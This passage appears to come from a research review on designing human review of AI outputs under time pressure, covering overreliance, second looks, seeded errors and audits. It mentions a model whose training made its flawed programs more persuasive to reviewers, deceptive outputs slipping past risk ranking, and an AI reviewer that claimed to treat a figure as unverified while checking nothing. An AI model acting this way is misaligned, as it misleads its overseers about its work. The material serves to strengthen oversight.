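Just over half of users also reported that the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on it. Developers had found ways to deal with most problems with AI review, such as giving the AI team-specific instructions, but Newman and colleagues identified no helpful strategy for overreliance. Many developers used several AI reviewers or ran repeated passes and rated this highly, though some interviewees noticed that the passes found the same issues.

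Most developers (71%) said their reviews now focused more on questions such as whether a change had the right design and purpose. This makes sense if automated tools reliably catch smaller errors. But a reviewer who thinks only about the design of a scheduling system is unlikely to test what happens when one class starts just as another ends.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched agents work. They mostly gave agents small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards. A few read every line, at least for important code, but many relied on shortcuts, such as checking the agent's plan instead of its code, skimming summaries, or treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library well.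 One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, though both agents could make the same mistake.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, so habits may have changed since then or differ elsewhere. The shortcuts would still miss the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The billing function passed its visible checks, and its plan could have correctly called for subtracting refunds.

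Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they also had to review the code again whenever an agent fixed something, because the agent might have changed other parts of it. This second look is at a new version, which may contain new errors. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have broken email viewing for nearly everyone. The team noticed only after accepting the change.

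## What the cases share, and designing review under time pressure

Unlike developers rechecking an agent's fix, people in most of the other cases returned to the same item, but the reviewer, the time or the evidence changed. The table gives one result from each case, with a dash where there is no comparable figure. The measures differ too much to rank the methods.

| Case | What changed | Reviewer | New information | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
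|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tools (Fleck and Mitroff) | People could reverse an answer after the picture had gone | Same | None | Fell from 27% to 10% | Stayed near zero | One keypress |
| Hidden letters (Li and colleagues) | The display appeared twice | Same | None | Clear letters: almost all due to chance, so another look could recover most | – | A second full search |
| Mammograms (Cooper and colleagues) | A second reader, with arbitration | Different | None for the second reader | Fell from 25% to 18% | Fell from 16,390 to 11,794 | About 69 seconds per woman, plus arbitration |
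| Lucent code (Porter and colleagues) | A second pair of reviewers | Different | Usually none | No significant change | – | Two more reviewers |
| Diagnoses (Canadian residents) | Instructions to reconsider | Same | None | Diagnoses not fully correct fell from 436 to 423, of 745 | – | 17 seconds per case |
| Rival arguments (Recchia and colleagues, Study 1) | An argument for each answer | Same | Yes | Fell by about 16 points (rough estimate) | No clear rise | Time to read two arguments |
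| Persuasive programs (Wen and colleagues) | The model's training; people looked only once | Same | None | Rose from 30% to 48% | About 38% both times (estimate) | About nine minutes per program |
| Silent defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | People chose their own extra checks | Same | Only if a check exposed the defect | Fixed 26 of 35 with diagnostic evidence, 2 of 36 without | – | 10.8 minutes when fixed, 5.8 when not |

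### Why some second looks worked

Much of the disagreement between these results arises because the reviewers lacked different things. People who pressed the wrong key needed only a way to correct their answer, and people who overlooked a clearly visible letter needed another chance to look. Neither would help a doctor who lacked the knowledge to recognise the right diagnosis.

Sample size and arbitration may explain why the mammogram and Lucent results seem to conflict, even though both cases added different people as reviewers. The English mammogram data covered enough women to reveal a modest benefit, while the Lucent comparison rests on only 45 inspections. The screening programme also used arbitration to remove false alarms.

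New information helps only if it bears on the error, and the generic tests in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study did not. The clearest example of relevant evidence helping is Lijo's experiment on checking company figures, in which an AI reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that escaped were in reviews where it never looked up such a line. People are less consistent, and in the coding study they sometimes misread relevant evidence.

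Warning the model did not ensure that it checked anything. Lijo told it to treat the drafting system's stated error rate as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

### Experiments that vary the time available

Few of the eight cases varied the time limit. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) did so with 316 people who spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens. Each choice was a logic puzzle with all the rules on screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%.

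Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, while others had to answer first, then saw it and could change their answer. Some worked without a clock, while others had a countdown that suggested one minute per puzzle. The researchers counted overreliance whenever someone gave the same wrong or inferior answer as the AI.

| Procedure | Overreliance, no clock | Overreliance, clock | Time per puzzle, no clock | Time per puzzle, clock | Accuracy, no clock | Accuracy, clock |
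|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 86 s | 44 s | 66% | 51% |
| Recommendation first | 41% | 59% | 76 s | 41 s | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79 s | 55 s | 79% | 76% |

Time pressure increased overreliance most when people saw the recommendation straight away. Answering before seeing it reduced overreliance but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two procedures. At the average speed, a person who sees the recommendation straight away completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes. Answering first on the same 29 would take about seven more minutes and avoid nearly two cases of overreliance.

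In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. The clock did not significantly increase overreliance, perhaps because people kept up their pace after it disappeared. If reviewers do the same, the effects of a rushed hour could last into the next one.

The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision people have to rush. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Cutting the time for the first answer had no consistent effect. Reviewers given a very short second look may therefore mostly keep their first verdict.

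Time pressure can affect experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates, and in each round half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Under time limits, this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI.

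These experts took a second look with new information. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have improved by simply looking again.

People may need enough time to benefit from forming their own view first. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about water contamination and 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

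With 10 minutes, essays scored an average of 3.8 points when the chatbot came early and 1.9 when it came late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, with averages of 4.5 for early access and 5.8 for late. The extra 20 minutes raised the average score by 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late and by 0.7 for those who got it early. The reversal was statistically significant overall, but the gap at 30 minutes was not significant on its own.

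The scores measured arguments and use of sources, so they don't show who would have caught more errors. But one result resembles a second look with new information. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about as many arguments. Some in the late-access group had written a one-sided draft, then added opposing points the chatbot had raised.

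*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things about an examiner's work, but the pattern suggests that people with too little time approve more.

A short check can still help if the reviewer chooses well what to check. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to cover every line. With one lookup, it found the faulty line about twice as often as a random choice would have.

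### Sixty minutes for sixty outputs

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for 60 AI outputs, six of them flawed. One error in five can't be found by reading, and each one-minute look finds half of the rest. The reviewer could look at everything once or concentrate on half of the outputs. Suppose also, for the false alarms in the table, that each look wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, independently of other looks, and that the test never flags a sound output. All the numbers are invented.

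| How the reviewer spends the hour | Errors in the outputs inspected | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at all 60 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Two looks at a random 30 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Two looks at the 30 riskiest | 5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| One look at the 30 riskiest, then a one-minute test of each | 5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

A reviewer who looks at everything once finds half of the 4.8 errors that reading can reveal, or 2.4. A reviewer who looks twice at a random half of the outputs finds three quarters of the detectable errors there, but that half contains only 2.4 of them, so the reviewer catches 1.8. If the reviewer instead looks twice at the riskiest half and it contains five errors, reading can reveal four of them and the reviewer catches three.

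The last plan uses the second minute to run a test that exposes half of the errors still present, including those that reading can't reveal. The first look catches two of the five errors and the test catches half of the remaining three. (If the test works without a first reading, running it once on all 60 outputs would catch 3.0.)

If the chosen half contains E errors, two looks catch 0.8 × 0.75 × E, or 0.6E. That exceeds the 2.4 errors caught by one look at everything only when E is more than four, so the chosen half must contain over two thirds of the errors. With a look and a test, the reviewer catches 0.7E, and the chosen half needs to contain only about 57% of the errors.

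The two-thirds threshold does not depend on how many errors are impossible to find by reading. If reviewers find a share p of the readable errors on each look, they find p(2 − p) of them in two looks. Reading a chosen half twice therefore finds more errors than reading everything once only if that half contains more than 1/(2 − p) of all errors. When reviewers find 90% of readable errors per look, the threshold is 91%, and a second look is rarely the best use of time. When they find only 10%, the threshold is 53%.

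The example leaves out the time it takes to rank the outputs by risk. It also assumes the ranking is right, but a deceptive output might look safe enough to be ranked in the unread half. The reviewer could spend six minutes on a random sample of that half. The expected catch would fall from 3.5 to about 3.2, but over time the organisation would learn what its ranking misses.

### Choosing a design

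These results suggest six design choices, most of which researchers have tested only partly, if at all, with people reviewing AI outputs.

| Design choice | Main cost | Tested with people reviewing AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | A short wait before decisions take effect | No |
| Selective reopening | Fewer looks at everything else | No; the main trial used mammograms |
| Changed method on the second look | Time to run a test or find a source | Partly; people in the coding study chose their own checks |
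| Independent verdict first | 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure | Yes, with AI advice on puzzles and simulated advice on meals |
| Seeded errors | Extra items to review | As a measure, yes; as a way to improve detection, no |
| Separate records | Time to log and audit decisions | No |

Reviewers should be able to undo a decision for a few seconds after making it, without reopening the output. The evidence that this helps comes only from easy visual searches, but an undo button is so easy to add that it may be worth having even if reviewers use it to correct only a few slips.

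**Selective reopening.** An organisation needs some way to tell which outputs deserve another look. In the coding study, people's confidence was a poor guide, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. On a five-point scale, those ratings averaged 4.14 when people caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

These ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed another, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. An organisation could therefore ask reviewers to rate how thoroughly they checked each output, then reopen the outputs where a reviewer's rating was below their own average. Reviewers might stop answering honestly if managers used the ratings to judge them.

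Automated screening can also determine what people see. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that first proposes specific errors in an AI's solution and then checks repeatedly whether they are real. With the same low limit on how many valid solutions could be rejected, it left experts an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than having models vote did. Most reviewers look for rare bad solutions, but this system was designed to find rare good ones among many bad ones.

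The best evidence for selective second readings is the Swedish screening trial that Gommers and colleagues report, although the trial changed other things too. Another option is to have AI do one of the two readings for every item. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more.

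Before letting low-risk outputs skip review, an organisation should thoroughly audit a sample of them. Lijo's rule of thumb is that about 3/q audited outputs in a row with no errors give 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 300 outputs. A one-minute look would not count as an audit if it misses more than half of the errors.

The second look should use a different method from the first. The first can be an ordinary reading, but the second should gather evidence that the reading could not provide, such as a source document or a test output.

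Omissions need yet another kind of check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. A person looking for omissions could list what the output should contain and search for each item. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling several reviewers may add more of them for a person to check.

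Prompting reviewers to look for omissions can also make them reject acceptable work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), AI models reviewed code changes written by other AI systems. Shown only the changes, GPT-4.1, an older model, caught 27% of real omissions and rejected almost no acceptable changes. With structured evidence about what might be missing, it caught 91% of defects but also rejected 86% of acceptable changes. It was rejecting nearly everything, with little ability to tell defective changes from acceptable ones (a sensitivity, or d′, of about 0.3).

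When a second person checks an output, the software can hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded their own. This takes almost no extra effort and should reduce the copying that Cooper and colleagues observed, although their data showed no clear effect on the number of cancers found.

Asking a reviewer to answer before seeing the AI's answer takes longer, so it makes the most sense for difficult or high-stakes outputs. In an exploratory analysis of time-pressured puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues found that people prone to overreliance scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, answering first slowed them down without making them noticeably more accurate. People less prone to overreliance gained little accuracy on hard puzzles by answering first.

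A reviewer with only a minute can't write an independent version of a 20-page report, but before opening the report they could note a rough estimate of its main figure, or the two or three points that a correct report must include. Researchers have not tested this shorter method.

**Seeded errors.** *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, throughout the work of a company's AI agents to measure how many get past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. The proposed system has not been tested.

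Reviewing seeded errors takes time from real work, and a few seeds give only an imprecise estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers miss about 30% of seeded errors, it takes about 80 seeds to estimate the miss rate to within ten percentage points. At one seed for every 20 real outputs, reviewers would have to check about 1,600 real outputs to see that many seeds.

Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which a figure belonged to another company, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. An organisation that planted mostly the easy kind would overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Organisations also need a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone uses the outputs.

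In visual search, the probe trials that Becker and colleagues tested also helped people detect the kinds of target the trials contained. It is unknown whether seeding errors in AI answers similarly helps readers detect other errors of the same kinds.

An organisation should record misses, false alarms and time separately. Seeded errors and audits reveal misses, while follow-up on flagged outputs reveals false alarms. Recording the first and second verdicts separately shows what the second look added. When the same person makes both checks in the same way, the two-look formula can give a rough estimate of how many errors that person will keep missing.

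*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each AI-written output, how much AI helped with the review, and which defects were found later and when. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* would split the delay into the time until an AI monitor flags a problem, the time until a person reviews it, and the time until someone fixes it. If most of the delay comes before the review starts, reading faster won't shorten it much.

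Reported errors alone can be misleading, because a fall could mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers are missing more. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that undetected errors increase when reviewers have too little time per output, and that an organisation can respond only to the errors it sees.

Records of time and misses also make it possible to compare the time faster review saves with the additional errors it lets through. Lijo divides the first by the second. If a faster procedure saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it saves 600 minutes, or ten hours, for each additional error. It is worthwhile only if an error takes less time than that to correct.
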